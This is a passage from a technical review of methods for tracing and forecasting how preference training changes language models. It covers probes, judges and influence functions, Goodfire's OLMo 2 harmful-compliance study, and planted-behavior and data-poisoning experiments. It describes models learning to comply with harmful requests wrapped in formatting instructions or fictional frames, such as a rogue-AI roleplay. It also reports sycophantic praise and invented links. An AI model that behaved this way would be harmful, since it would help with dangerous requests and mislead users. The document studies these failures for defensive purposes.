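Suppose activations had only two numbers and *b* = (2, 1). A pair whose chosen answer averages (4, 3) and whose rejected answer averages (1, 1) has *d* = (3, 2). Its cosine with *b* is 0.99, so the change from the rejected answer to the chosen one is in almost the same direction as the change in the model's answers from before DPO to after. A pair with *d* = (−2, 1) has a cosine of −0.6 and should teach roughly the opposite.

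Goodfire also checked that the direction affects behavior. When they added *b* to the SFT model's activations during generation, the model complied with the kind of request under study. They tried this at layers 16 to 26 and chose layer 20 for the ranking because it was among the most effective.

A variant of the probe works without comparing checkpoints. The investigator has a model write answers that clearly show the behavior and others that lack it, then trains a logistic regression classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction *w*. An example with average activations *h* gets the score *w* · (*h* − μ), where μ is the average over the training set. This variant can score SFT examples, which have only one answer. But *w* reflects any difference that separates the two sets of answers, so if the hedging answers are also longer,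 a probe for hedging will partly measure length.

### Ranking with a judge

Goodfire used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rank preference pairs. The judge rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 100, and each pair's score was the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. An SFT example has only one answer, which the judge can rate against a written description of the behavior.

Judging all 378,000 pairs cost about $500, while the probe took about 12 H100-hours, or $30. A judge has to read the data again for each new behavior, whereas an investigator can store the activations and reuse them with other probes. But a judge needs only a description of the behavior, which anyone can read and revise. Goodfire tried a longer rubric that also rated how well answers followed the prompt's instructions, but the results did not improve significantly.

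### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues connect probes to influence functions. Their method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula ∇φᵀ*H*⁻¹*u* but changes the target measurement. Instead of the log-probability of particular test answers, it uses the activations along a direction *v* that stands for the behavior:

φ = *v* · *a*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the vector of activations at one layer when the model reads the test text *x*. The direction can come from a probe. Simple probe scores then follow from a series of approximations:

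1. Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each of the model's weights. By the chain rule, ∇φ = *J*testᵀ*v*. The training example's update direction is *u* = −*J*trainᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations.
2. Replace the Hessian *H* with the identity matrix. The score becomes −*v*ᵀ*J*test*J*trainᵀ*g*.
3. Replace *J*test*J*trainᵀ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −*v* · *g*. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign.)
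4. Assume that −*g* points from the activations of the model's own answer toward those of the training answer. The score becomes *v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(own answer)], known as the projection difference.
5. Drop the model's own answer. The remaining score, *v* · *a*(training answer), is called the vector filter.

Goodfire's score resembles the projection difference, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own and a cosine instead of a dot product.

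The third step makes the strongest assumption, that every update carries over equally well from the training example to the test text, whatever the example is about. The matrix *J*test*J*trainᵀ describes how far an update actually carries over, and this step replaces it with the identity. The fourth step would be exact if training minimized half the squared distance between the two sets of activations, but the real loss depends on next-token probabilities computed several layers later. The derivation therefore explains why probes and influence functions can agree but doesn't guarantee that they will.

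The approximations save a lot of time. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples, leaving out the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian:

| Method | Seconds | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | gradients, with test answers as the target |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | gradients, with a direction as the target |
| Projection difference | 142 | activations of the training answer and the model's own |
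| Vector filter | 57 | activations of the training answer |

At these speeds, the vector filter would take about 15 hours to score Tülu 3's SFT set and Concept Influence nearly 13 days.

To test the rankings on emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on their four half-misaligned datasets. A judge scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Selection mattered most for insecure code, where Qwen scored about 1 for evil after training on the whole dataset and around ten times as high after training on only the top-ranked examples.

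The low-compute scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were much less reliable for math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This fits the weakness of the third step. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so only examples more sycophantic than its usual answers would change it.

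They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real post-training dataset of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter needed the least compute and gave the best result on real data, although there was little harm to prevent.

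*Where Did It Go Wrong?* uses the gradient *g* but not the gradients for the model's weights. It joins the activations at the end of the prompt to *g* at the first token of the answer, then compares examples by cosine similarity. When the researchers hid harmful examples in ordinary instruction data, the method's AUPRC was at least 0.997 on three models, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for LESS. The hidden examples had harmful prompts like those in the test, so the prompt activations alone may have been enough to identify them.

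### What each method can miss

A judge can use only what is visible in the text, so it may miss much of what an example teaches. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers gave OLMo 2 1B an instruction that biased it toward sycophancy or misalignment, then measured how much the instruction raised its preference for the chosen answer in each pair of an earlier Tülu preference set. Of the 740,000 pairs, they kept the 25,000 with the largest increases. Other models trained on these pairs with DPO showed more of the intended trait than models trained the same way on random pairs, although the prompts were unrelated to the trait. A judge reading the pairs one at a time could easily find nothing suspicious.

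Probing relies on the assumption that a single direction captures the behavior. Earlier experiments support this assumption for refusal, which they could suppress or induce by changing activations along one direction. However, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) models refusal as a rule that combines several internal features, and traces how each SFT example would change that rule. Sycophancy may be harder to capture with one direction, since flattering a user's poem and abandoning a correct answer could depend on different features.

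A preference probe also doesn't account for the answer the model would have given on its own. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a DPO run on the HH-Harmless dataset, starting from the OLMo 3 SFT model. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the differences pointed toward safety, but the model became less safe. The researchers attribute this to even the chosen answers being much less safe than the model's own.

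A probe also doesn't account for the order of training. It scores every pair at one checkpoint, so a pair gets the same score whether it appears early or late in training.

Gradient scores depend on φ and its reference answers. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a training example can score highly because it and the test text share a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. In refusals, that feature could be an opening apology. A behavior vector built from the same refusals would have the same flaw.

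Every method ranks some examples highest, even if no small group of examples is responsible for the behavior. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an early attempt to trace internal concept directions to training data, found that networks still learned a concept when trained without the examples ranked as important for it.

### Where gradients still lead

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings from gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another, and how much they agreed depended on the task. An investigator who replaces gradients with a probe is therefore likely to get a different list of training examples to examine, not just a better or worse version of the same list.

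On OLMo 2, Goodfire's probe reduced harmful compliance more than its gradient method when the researchers removed the most pairs. Gradients have done better where how harmful an example looks to a reader is a poor guide to its effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the OLMo 3 7B SFT model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. WildGuard labeled all of them unsafe, so the researchers ranked them by the probability WildGuard assigned to that label. They retrained 12 times per condition.

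| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% EK-FAC ranked most influential | about 40% |
| The 20% EK-FAC ranked least influential | almost 55% |
| The 20% WildGuard ranked most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% WildGuard ranked least harmful | about 47% |

Recognizing bad advice more accurately did not make a method better at finding the advice that mattered most. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC), but removing examples by EK-FAC score worked at least as well. Selecting training data with a judge given a detailed rubric covering wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities also had less effect than selecting it with EK-FAC.

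Part of the reason may be that influence depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models correlated mostly at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negatively for career and educational advice. A judge that reads only the text gives the same ranking for every model.

Gradients also have an advantage when harmful effects come from data that looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored Tülu 3's SFT examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20 percent. Training on the remaining examples lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22 percent compared with training on the full set. It also worked better than filtering with a judge. The removed examples included failed tool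 calls and arithmetic told as stories, which a judge looking for harm would be unlikely to flag.

Their method also weakens the argument that probes need less compute. It computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100s (8 GPU-hours), less than Goodfire's probe needed for 378,000 pairs. The comparison is rough because the runs may differ in model size and text length, and each pair has two answers. The method also omits the curvature correction, and the researchers chose the four blocks using a mathematics test, not a safety test.

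### Copying gradient rankings into a small model

Kachler and colleagues found another way to save compute with Influcoder, a small model trained on gradient scores for a sample of the data. The model is an encoder with 68 million weights, which turns each text into one vector. They computed LoRA gradients of Qwen3-4B on a sample of Dolci examples and on reasoning questions, and took the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and each question's. They then trained the encoder so that the cosines between its vectors ranked the examples in the same order. One part of the training loss rewards correlation across all the examples in a batch, and another gives extra weight to the highest-ranked ones.

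The encoder scored new examples 35 times as fast as LoGra, a compressed-gradient method, running on Qwen3-4B. With only 300 training samples, it matched the large model's gradient rankings more closely than gradients from smaller Qwen models did. An activation-based method matched those rankings less closely than any of the gradient methods did.

Kachler and colleagues also ran DATE-LM's search for toxic examples, with a different target model. The encoder's AUPRC was 0.65 and 0.71 in the two versions of the test, close to LESS (0.66 and 0.76) and well above activation similarity (0.40 and 0.42). In the first version, the encoder took about six minutes including setup, while LESS took 80. The encoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data absent from its training, so an investigator working with a mixture as varied as Tülu 3's would need to compute gradients for samples from every source.

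## Which preference pairs made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests?

In the pairs most clearly responsible, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused it. Goodfire found them in OLMo 2's preference data with its activation probe. Retraining without the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest cut harmful compliance by 63 percent. Nobody had planted these pairs, whereas earlier tests by Jiao and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues relied mostly on harmful examples that researchers had added to the data.

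### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B answered certain harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. Each included an added instruction about form, such as a word limit or a tone. Goodfire calls this instruction a distractor because it doesn't make the request less harmful. In one example, a request for a dishonest message, the DPO model complied in 95 percent of its answers when the prompt set a word limit and never complied without one. The SFT model never complied with either prompt.

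Ai2's own evaluation gave little sign of the change. Walsh and colleagues report that the 7B model's average on the safety benchmarks fell from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 66.9 to 73.0. An average over several benchmarks can easily hide a failure that depends on how a prompt is worded. The average the team plotted to compare DPO learning rates left out safety.

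Goodfire noticed the behavior in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. To measure it, they searched the collection for prompts that ended in a constraint, usually in parentheses, and had GPT-5-mini decide whether the request was harmful without the constraint. This search provided the 120 evaluation prompts, each with 100 scored answers. The harmful response rate rose sharply from SFT to DPO, but only when the constraint was present.

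These 120 prompts all have nearly the same format, so Goodfire also tried a set with more natural wording and found a similar increase. The effect was even stronger in OLMo 2 32B, although Ai2's safety average for that model fell by only 1.9 points during DPO. According to Ai2, preference training on OLMo 3's Dolci data also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

The study reports percentage reductions from a fairly low rate of harmful responses. Wizwand's *LLM Safety on Safety Evaluation Set*, a web page that collects published results, lists 25 harmful response rates from the study, the lowest being 1.66 percent for a probe run. If that run is the one with a 78 percent reduction described below, the model retrained on unedited data gave harmful answers about 7.5 percent of the time. It would reach that rate by answering only nine of the 120 prompts harmfully every time, so a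 few prompts could change which method scores better in a close comparison.

### How the three methods ranked the pairs

The probe and the gradient method started from the same 150 prompts. To find them, Goodfire had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories and added one to three of 12 handwritten formatting instructions to each. Each checkpoint answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without them. Goodfire kept a request only if GPT-5-mini scored the DPO model's answers with the instructions as harmful, but not its answers without them or any of the other checkpoint's answers. This left 150 requests, or about 2 percent.

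The probe computed the average change in activations from the SFT model's answers to the DPO model's, then ranked preference pairs by how closely the change from the rejected to the chosen answer matched it. Adding the probe's direction to the SFT model's activations had almost no effect on its responses to harmful requests without a formatting instruction, so the direction seems specific to the behavior rather than a general push toward compliance.

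For the gradient ranking, Goodfire adapted LESS from supervised examples to preference pairs by using the DPO loss throughout. They kept its original settings, including a LoRA of rank 128, a warm-up on a random 5 percent of the data (about 19,000 pairs) and gradients reduced to 8,192 dimensions. They made each of the 150 prompts into a target pair, with a harmful answer as chosen and a harmless answer as rejected.

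The language-model judge ranked the pairs by how much more toxic it rated the chosen answer than the rejected one, so it needed no target prompts.

Goodfire gives the size of the preference set as 378,000 pairs, but Walsh and colleagues list 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B. If Goodfire retrained the 7B model on the 13B set, some of the ranked pairs were not used to train the released 7B model. The reductions would still be valid, because Goodfire measured them against its own run on the unedited set, but they would apply to that run and not to Ai2's.

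### What retraining showed

Goodfire removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs in each ranking (about 0.8, 3 or 8 percent of the dataset), then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In further runs, it removed the same numbers of pairs at random, or kept the top pairs and swapped their labels. Using any of the three rankings reduced the behavior, and using the probe's ranking reduced it most.

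| Edit to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% | slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | slightly more over-refusal, slightly worse mathematics |
| Remove every pair involving four of the source models | 84% | no significant change in mathematics |

Removing pairs had no noticeable effect on scores for IFEval or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Goodfire measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reductions also persisted when Goodfire added two randomly chosen instructions from a more varied pool to each request, although that check used only ten requests.

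When Goodfire removed only 3,000 pairs, the judge and LESS both reduced the behavior more than the probe did, so either would have been better for an investigator who wanted a short list of suspect pairs to read. The judge's ranking may weaken further down the list because most pairs have no toxic answer. Once the pairs with a clear difference in toxicity run out, the judge has little basis for ordering the rest, but the probe can still separate them.

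Swapping labels adds pairs that teach refusal, so the 78 percent figure is stronger evidence about how to repair the model than about what caused the behavior. The 63 percent figure is better evidence of cause, but it leaves more than a third of the behavior unexplained. Some of the rest may come from similar pairs ranked below the top 30,000, and from pairs with no harmful content that taught the model to satisfy formatting instructions in general. A probe built from refusals and harmful answers could easily rank those formatting pairs low.

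LESS's weaker result at 30,000 pairs provides little evidence about gradient methods in general. Its scores came from a substitute LoRA model trained for four passes over 5 percent of the pairs, which is a fifth of the training in the real run and involves a different set of weights. Xia and colleagues designed LESS to select data for one model using another, not to reconstruct a particular run. Its cosine similarity also discards the sigmoid weight that determines how far each pair moves the model, and it doesn't account for how an early pair changes the effect of later ones. A metagradient computed through the actual DPO stage would include both, but Goodfire did not test an end-to-end method.

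### What the rankings cost

After Goodfire built the probe, scoring the full dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Goodfire calls this a tenfold saving.

The comparison leaves out the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Two checkpoints answering 8,000 requests 100 times each, with and without instructions, produce 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to score. At the price per answer that Goodfire paid for the judge ranking, this would cost around $2,100. LESS needed the same prompts, so the judge may have been the cheapest method for this one behavior. However, a smaller search might have been enough, and an investigator needs some prompts that trigger the behavior anyway to measure it.

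The compute savings also look smaller once retraining is included. If DPO runs at the same speed as it did for Tülu 3 8B, one run on 378,000 pairs takes about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the whole LESS ranking. Testing three rankings at three sizes takes nine such runs, not counting controls or label swaps.

### How a grader could produce these pairs

The probe's top-ranked pairs have harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In each of the top five, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Four of the prompts asked for crude or sexual comedy, mostly about real people or well-known characters, and the other asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. Goodfire says such pairs often appear mislabeled.

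GPT-4o may nevertheless have graded them exactly as instructed. Harmlessness was not among the four qualities that Ai2 asked it to rate. The following ratings are invented, but they show how a refusal can end up with the lower average:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies in the requested format | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
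| Refuses | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |

A formatting instruction makes this outcome more likely because it gives the grader one more explicit requirement that a refusal fails to meet. DPO on these pairs makes the model more likely to comply when a prompt contains such an instruction, which matches the behavior Goodfire observed.

The way Ai2 picked rejected answers adds to the problem. Suppose four models answer a harmful prompt, as in Tülu 3, and the grader scores compliance above refusal. If only one model complies, its answer is chosen and the rejected answer is always a refusal. If two comply, the rejected answer is a refusal two times out of three. The 20 models in OLMo 2's pool probably often differed in which prompts they refused.

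A different judge might not have helped. Lambert and colleagues compared GPT-4o with several other judges on 10,000 prompts while developing the Tülu 3 recipe. Overall performance was similar across judges, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. The choice of qualities to rate probably matters more than the choice of judge. Regrading OLMo 2's answers with harmlessness as a fifth quality would test this.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. When Goodfire had its own judge rate instruction-following as well as toxicity, the new ranking didn't reduce the behavior any further. GPT-4o also didn't always prefer compliance. In the five pairs at the bottom of the probe's ranking, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one complied, even though some of those prompts also contained detailed instructions. One of the prompts asked only for a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a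 children's television show.

That last pair also suggests why over-refusal rose slightly. The probe separates compliance from refusal, and models sometimes refused harmless requests. Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs probably also removed some that taught the model to answer edgy but acceptable requests.

### Which source models contributed most

Each answer in the dataset comes from one of 20 known models, so Goodfire could check whether a few of them were disproportionately responsible for the harmful compliance. For each model, they calculated the share of its chosen answers that were in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair with an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares, and retrained.

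They repeated this with rankings based on four measures: the probe, the judge's toxicity ratings, the judge's ratings of both toxicity and instruction-following, and a variant of the probe. The variant compares each pair with all 150 behavior vectors separately and keeps the best match, so it can detect a pair that strongly resembles one instance of the behavior but not the average. Ranking with this variant gave the most effective set of models to remove.

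But each ranking produced a different set of four. If a few lax models had been the main source of the behavior, those models should have appeared in every set. This edit also removes far more data than the others. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37 percent of the pairs, or some 140,000, would include an answer from at least one of any four models. Removing them would make DPO more than a third shorter. That alone would leave the model closer to the SFT checkpoint, which still refused. The 84 percent reduction is therefore weak evidence that particular models were responsible, although the edit is useful to a developer willing to give up that much data.

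### Pairs that taught the opposite lesson

Goodfire also tried to find behaviors without knowing what to look for. They randomly sampled prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and pairs from the preference data, then computed a behavior vector for each prompt and a difference vector for each pair. They put the cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors in a grid, with one row per prompt and one column per pair. To place related rows and columns next to each other, they reordered the grid using Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure that repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

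Several of the resulting clusters matched changes that DPO had made to the model. One reflected changes in formatting, and another reflected wordier greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. Only some of these requests had formatting instructions, and Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have revealed the specific pattern it studied. Goodfire's retraining experiments all concerned this one behavior, so they don't show how well the probe would trace others.

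In one of the two harmful-request clusters, the chosen answers complied and the rejected ones refused, so the preference pairs reinforced compliance. In the other, the chosen answers refused, but the model still learned to comply with requests of this kind.

The refusal-teaching pairs may have been too few or too weak. They probably had some effect, because DPO gives a pair more weight as the model moves away from the pair's preferred answer, so these pairs would have opposed compliance more strongly as it increased. A run without them would show how much worse the behavior could have become. A developer who finds examples of refusal in a preference set can't assume that training on it will preserve refusal, because the outcome depends on the combined effect of all the pairs.

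## Can the effects of a preference dataset be predicted before training?

A developer can predict many of the changes that DPO will make by comparing the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers before training starts. These predictions work best for broad tendencies, such as style and readiness to refuse, and less well for habits that appear only on certain kinds of prompts.

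Attribution starts with a behavior in a trained model and ranks the examples that may have caused it, whereas a forecast uses the dataset and the untrained model to estimate the combined effect of all the pairs. Goodfire found that some pairs in the OLMo 2 preference data rewarded refusal and others rewarded compliance. A list of the most influential pairs could not have shown in advance whether training would increase refusal or compliance overall.

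### Comparing the concepts in the two answers

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a later Goodfire paper, forecasts the effects of training on Dolci, the preference data behind OLMo 3. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into a product, Silico, which it promotes alongside the paper in *Predictive Data Debugging*.

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, tends to be active on texts that have something in common, such as apologies or tables. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. They then combined features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters, each standing for a broader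 concept. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Run both answers of each preference pair through the SFT model and record which features appear in each answer. A feature counts if it is active on more than 1 percent of the answer's tokens.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. For Dolci this produced 512 groups with a median size of 401 pairs.
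3. Score each pair on each concept. Count the concept's features that appear only in the chosen answer, subtract those that appear only in the rejected answer, and divide by the number of features in the cluster.
4. Average the scores within each group and subtract the average over all other pairs.
5. Keep only the effects that have the same sign in both halves of the dataset.

Suppose a refusal concept has ten features. In one pair, one feature appears in both answers and five appear only in the rejected answer, so the pair scores −0.5. If the average score is −0.4 among pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 elsewhere, the effect for crime fiction is −0.35. DPO should therefore make the model refuse crime fiction requests less often.

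The second step does not use the preference labels because grouping pairs by the difference between their answers would guarantee a difference between the groups. The subtraction in the fourth step removes patterns found across the whole dataset. For example, if chosen answers are generally longer, they will contain more features of almost every kind.

The probe used on OLMo 2 needed prompts on which the behavior had already changed. This method needs no examples of a behavior, so it can draw attention to changes that nobody thought to test for.

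A second version selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a given concept, then measures how their chosen and rejected answers differ. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the forecasts, the team trained the Llama model with DPO on Dolci's preference pairs. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster had changed. They compared these changes with the differences between chosen and rejected answers in the data. In the first version of the method, the differences in the data accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the changes across clusters (R² = 0.9).

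The version that starts from prompts had a lower R², 0.58. *Anatomy of Post-Training* attributes this to the size of the prompt clusters, which often cover only about 0.1 percent of the data and may be too small to change the model noticeably.

The figure of 0.9 is good evidence that the data contain a strong signal about what DPO will change. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and the test prompts came from that same dataset. It also concerns the activity of internal features rather than how often users would see a behavior. The clusters may not be independent, because a shift toward longer, more heavily formatted answers could move many of them at once. A few large changes might therefore account for much of the fit.

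The validation compares the two versions with each other, but not with a simpler predictor such as a language-model judge. Goodfire argues that a judge has to guess what a model will learn from the data, while its own method can measure it. A direct comparison would test that argument. The announcement also mentions predicting the effects of reinforcement learning, but the tests covered only DPO.

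### Weaker refusals

The method found groups of pairs in Dolci whose chosen answers complied with unsafe requests. DPO did make the Llama model comply with more unsafe requests, and the same happened in three other models, including one trained on the Tülu 3 preference data. The table shows the average rate of harmful responses across a set of safety benchmarks.

| Model and preference data | After SFT | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
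|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolci | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Dolci | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, Dolci | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B, Tülu 3 | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The pairs behind the change often used a fictional frame to excuse compliance. In one, the prompt described an invented world without ethics and asked the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer in an unnamed substance. The chosen answer played along and the rejected one refused. The DPO model behaved similarly. When a prompt presented a question about illegally modifying a handgun as research for a thriller, the DPO model tried to help, while the SFT model refused.

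The simplest fix was to remove pairs. The forecast had revealed the problem, but the team chose which pairs to remove with a probe much like the one used on OLMo 2, rather than with the concept clusters. They computed a refusal direction from the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then scored both answers of each pair along it. They removed the 5 percent of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeded the chosen answer's by the most, or about 13,000 pairs in Dolci.

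Reward shaping keeps every pair but changes how strongly it affects the model. It adds an offset *c* to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β*m* + *c*)

For this repair, *c* is positive when the chosen answer refuses less than the rejected one, and negative when it refuses more. At the start of DPO, an offset of 2 lowers a pair's sigmoid weight from 0.5 to 0.12, and an offset of −2 raises it to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs where the chosen answer refuses less, and more from pairs where it refuses more, which can make the model refuse more often than it did before DPO.

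Both repairs worked, but reward shaping made the models refuse more harmless requests that resemble jailbreak attempts than filtering did. The four models complied with these requests 98 to 100 percent of the time after ordinary DPO, 93 to 98 percent after filtering, and 80 to 96 percent after reward shaping. The lowest rate, 80 percent, was for OLMo 3 7B.

Filtering looks like the better compromise. It reduced harmful responses to the SFT level or lower in every model and kept average benchmark accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the team tried several settings on the two smaller models and reported the best. The comparison also lacks a run with a random 5 percent of pairs removed.

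A third repair, activation steering, was less reliable. It adds a direction for compliance to the model's activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward compliance. The harmful response rate fell to 5.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 17.9 percent in Tülu 3 70B. Steering the rejected answers toward refusal instead lowered the Tülu figure to 8.8 percent.

### Habits limited to certain prompts

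The team found four narrower behaviors with the version of the method that starts from prompts, and tested each on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts.

| Behavior and measure | After SFT | After DPO | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, total number | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users asking nonsensical physics questions, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
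| Crude fan fiction, average of seven content ratings | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The invented links appeared when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. In one Dolci pair, the prompt was about the stigma of unemployment. The chosen answer linked to academic articles, while the rejected answer named agencies without linking to them. To count invented links, a program tried to open each link in the trained model's answers and recorded those that failed. The count is approximate because some working sites reject automated requests.

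The best repair removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, or 3.75 percent of the dataset. It eliminated only 58 of the 375 additional invented links, but this was the only statistically significant improvement among the four behaviors. Reward shaping did little, leaving between 399 and 429 invented links depending on its strength.

On a suite of 15 sycophancy tests, the SFT model already scored high, and DPO made only a slight difference. The increase in sycophancy was confined to physics questions. In one Dolci pair, a user asked about the double-slit experiment. The chosen answer praised the user for thinking deeply, then explained the physics. The rejected answer praised the subject instead of the user, and more mildly.

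The questions in the published examples are genuine, but the test prompts contained fake equations, so the praise apparently extended to nonsensical questions. The judge, GPT-5.5, scored only how much the answer praised the user's question, so a higher score doesn't show that the model accepted the false physics. The strongest reward shaping removed a little under half of the increase in praise, but this reduction was not statistically significant, so reward shaping is at best a partial fix.

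The repairs failed almost entirely for the other two habits. The fan-fiction prompts were requests for stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, and the rejected answers were polite refusals. Removing the whole prompt cluster, about 0.3 percent of the pairs, left the rating slightly higher than after ordinary DPO.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* suggests that such habits are hard to change because the data contain few clear examples and the habits overlap with broader ones. The team saw similar overlap in formatting, where most repairs meant to reduce one feature, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as emoji and tables.

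However, a narrow target isn't always a problem. In another experiment, the team used reward shaping to encourage poetic language in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, or 2.4 percent of Dolci. The model's creative writing became more poetic, while its other answers stayed nearly the same.

Delta learning, the source of about half of Dolci's pairs, could explain several of these habits. The larger Qwen model may add more links and praise than the smaller one, or refuse less. Checking which models wrote the answers in each cluster would test this.

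### The planted goblins

To test the repairs on a behavior with a known cause, the team deliberately trained a model to mention goblins. They selected 13,680 preference pairs, about 5 percent of Dolci, and had GPT-4.1-mini write new answers, with the word "goblin" only in the chosen ones. The team also rewrote about 5 percent of the SFT answers to mention goblins, because changing the preference pairs alone produced the behavior only with DPO settings that harmed the model's abilities.

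The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. The team then tried four repairs during DPO:

- Reward shaping reduced the weight of pairs whose chosen answers showed the goblin habit.
- Activation steering supplied the goblin direction during training, so that the weights had less to learn.
- Inoculation prompting added an explicit request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model could treat the habit as a response to that request.
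- Token filtering excluded the goblin-related words from training.

All four methods prevented the model from learning the goblin habit. Token filtering did worse than the other three on more diffuse traits that the team planted in the same way, such as formality and overconfidence. It works better on the goblin habit because that habit depends on particular words.

This was an easy case. The direction that the team built for goblins perfectly separated answers with and without the habit on 200 held-out prompts, and few natural behaviors are likely to be so distinct. The team also built that direction from examples of the habit, so they already knew what to look for. Goodfire states that its pipeline both identified and removed the goblins, but the paper's account of this experiment covers only the removal.

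### Forecasting changes in OLMo 3's values

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tested a simpler forecast on OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They measured which values the model favored in its answers at successive stages of post-training. The model's preference for safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO.

One method forecasts how DPO will change a model's values by representing each value as a direction in the model's activations. For each preference pair, it takes the dot product of that direction with the chosen response's activations minus the rejected response's. The average over the dataset is the value's score, and the values with the highest scores should rise the most relative to the others. These predictions require no training, and they had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

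Most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often. Sun and colleagues therefore think their method was probably detecting refusal, a simpler tendency that many of the values share. If so, a correlation across many values may reflect little more than one correct prediction about refusal. That still supports the finding that preference data can reveal a loss of refusals before training, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict values in general.

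A forecast based only on the chosen and rejected answers can also get the direction of the effect wrong, because it doesn't account for how safe the model's own answers already are. This happened in the HH-Harmless run described earlier.

### Correct forecasts with uncertain causes

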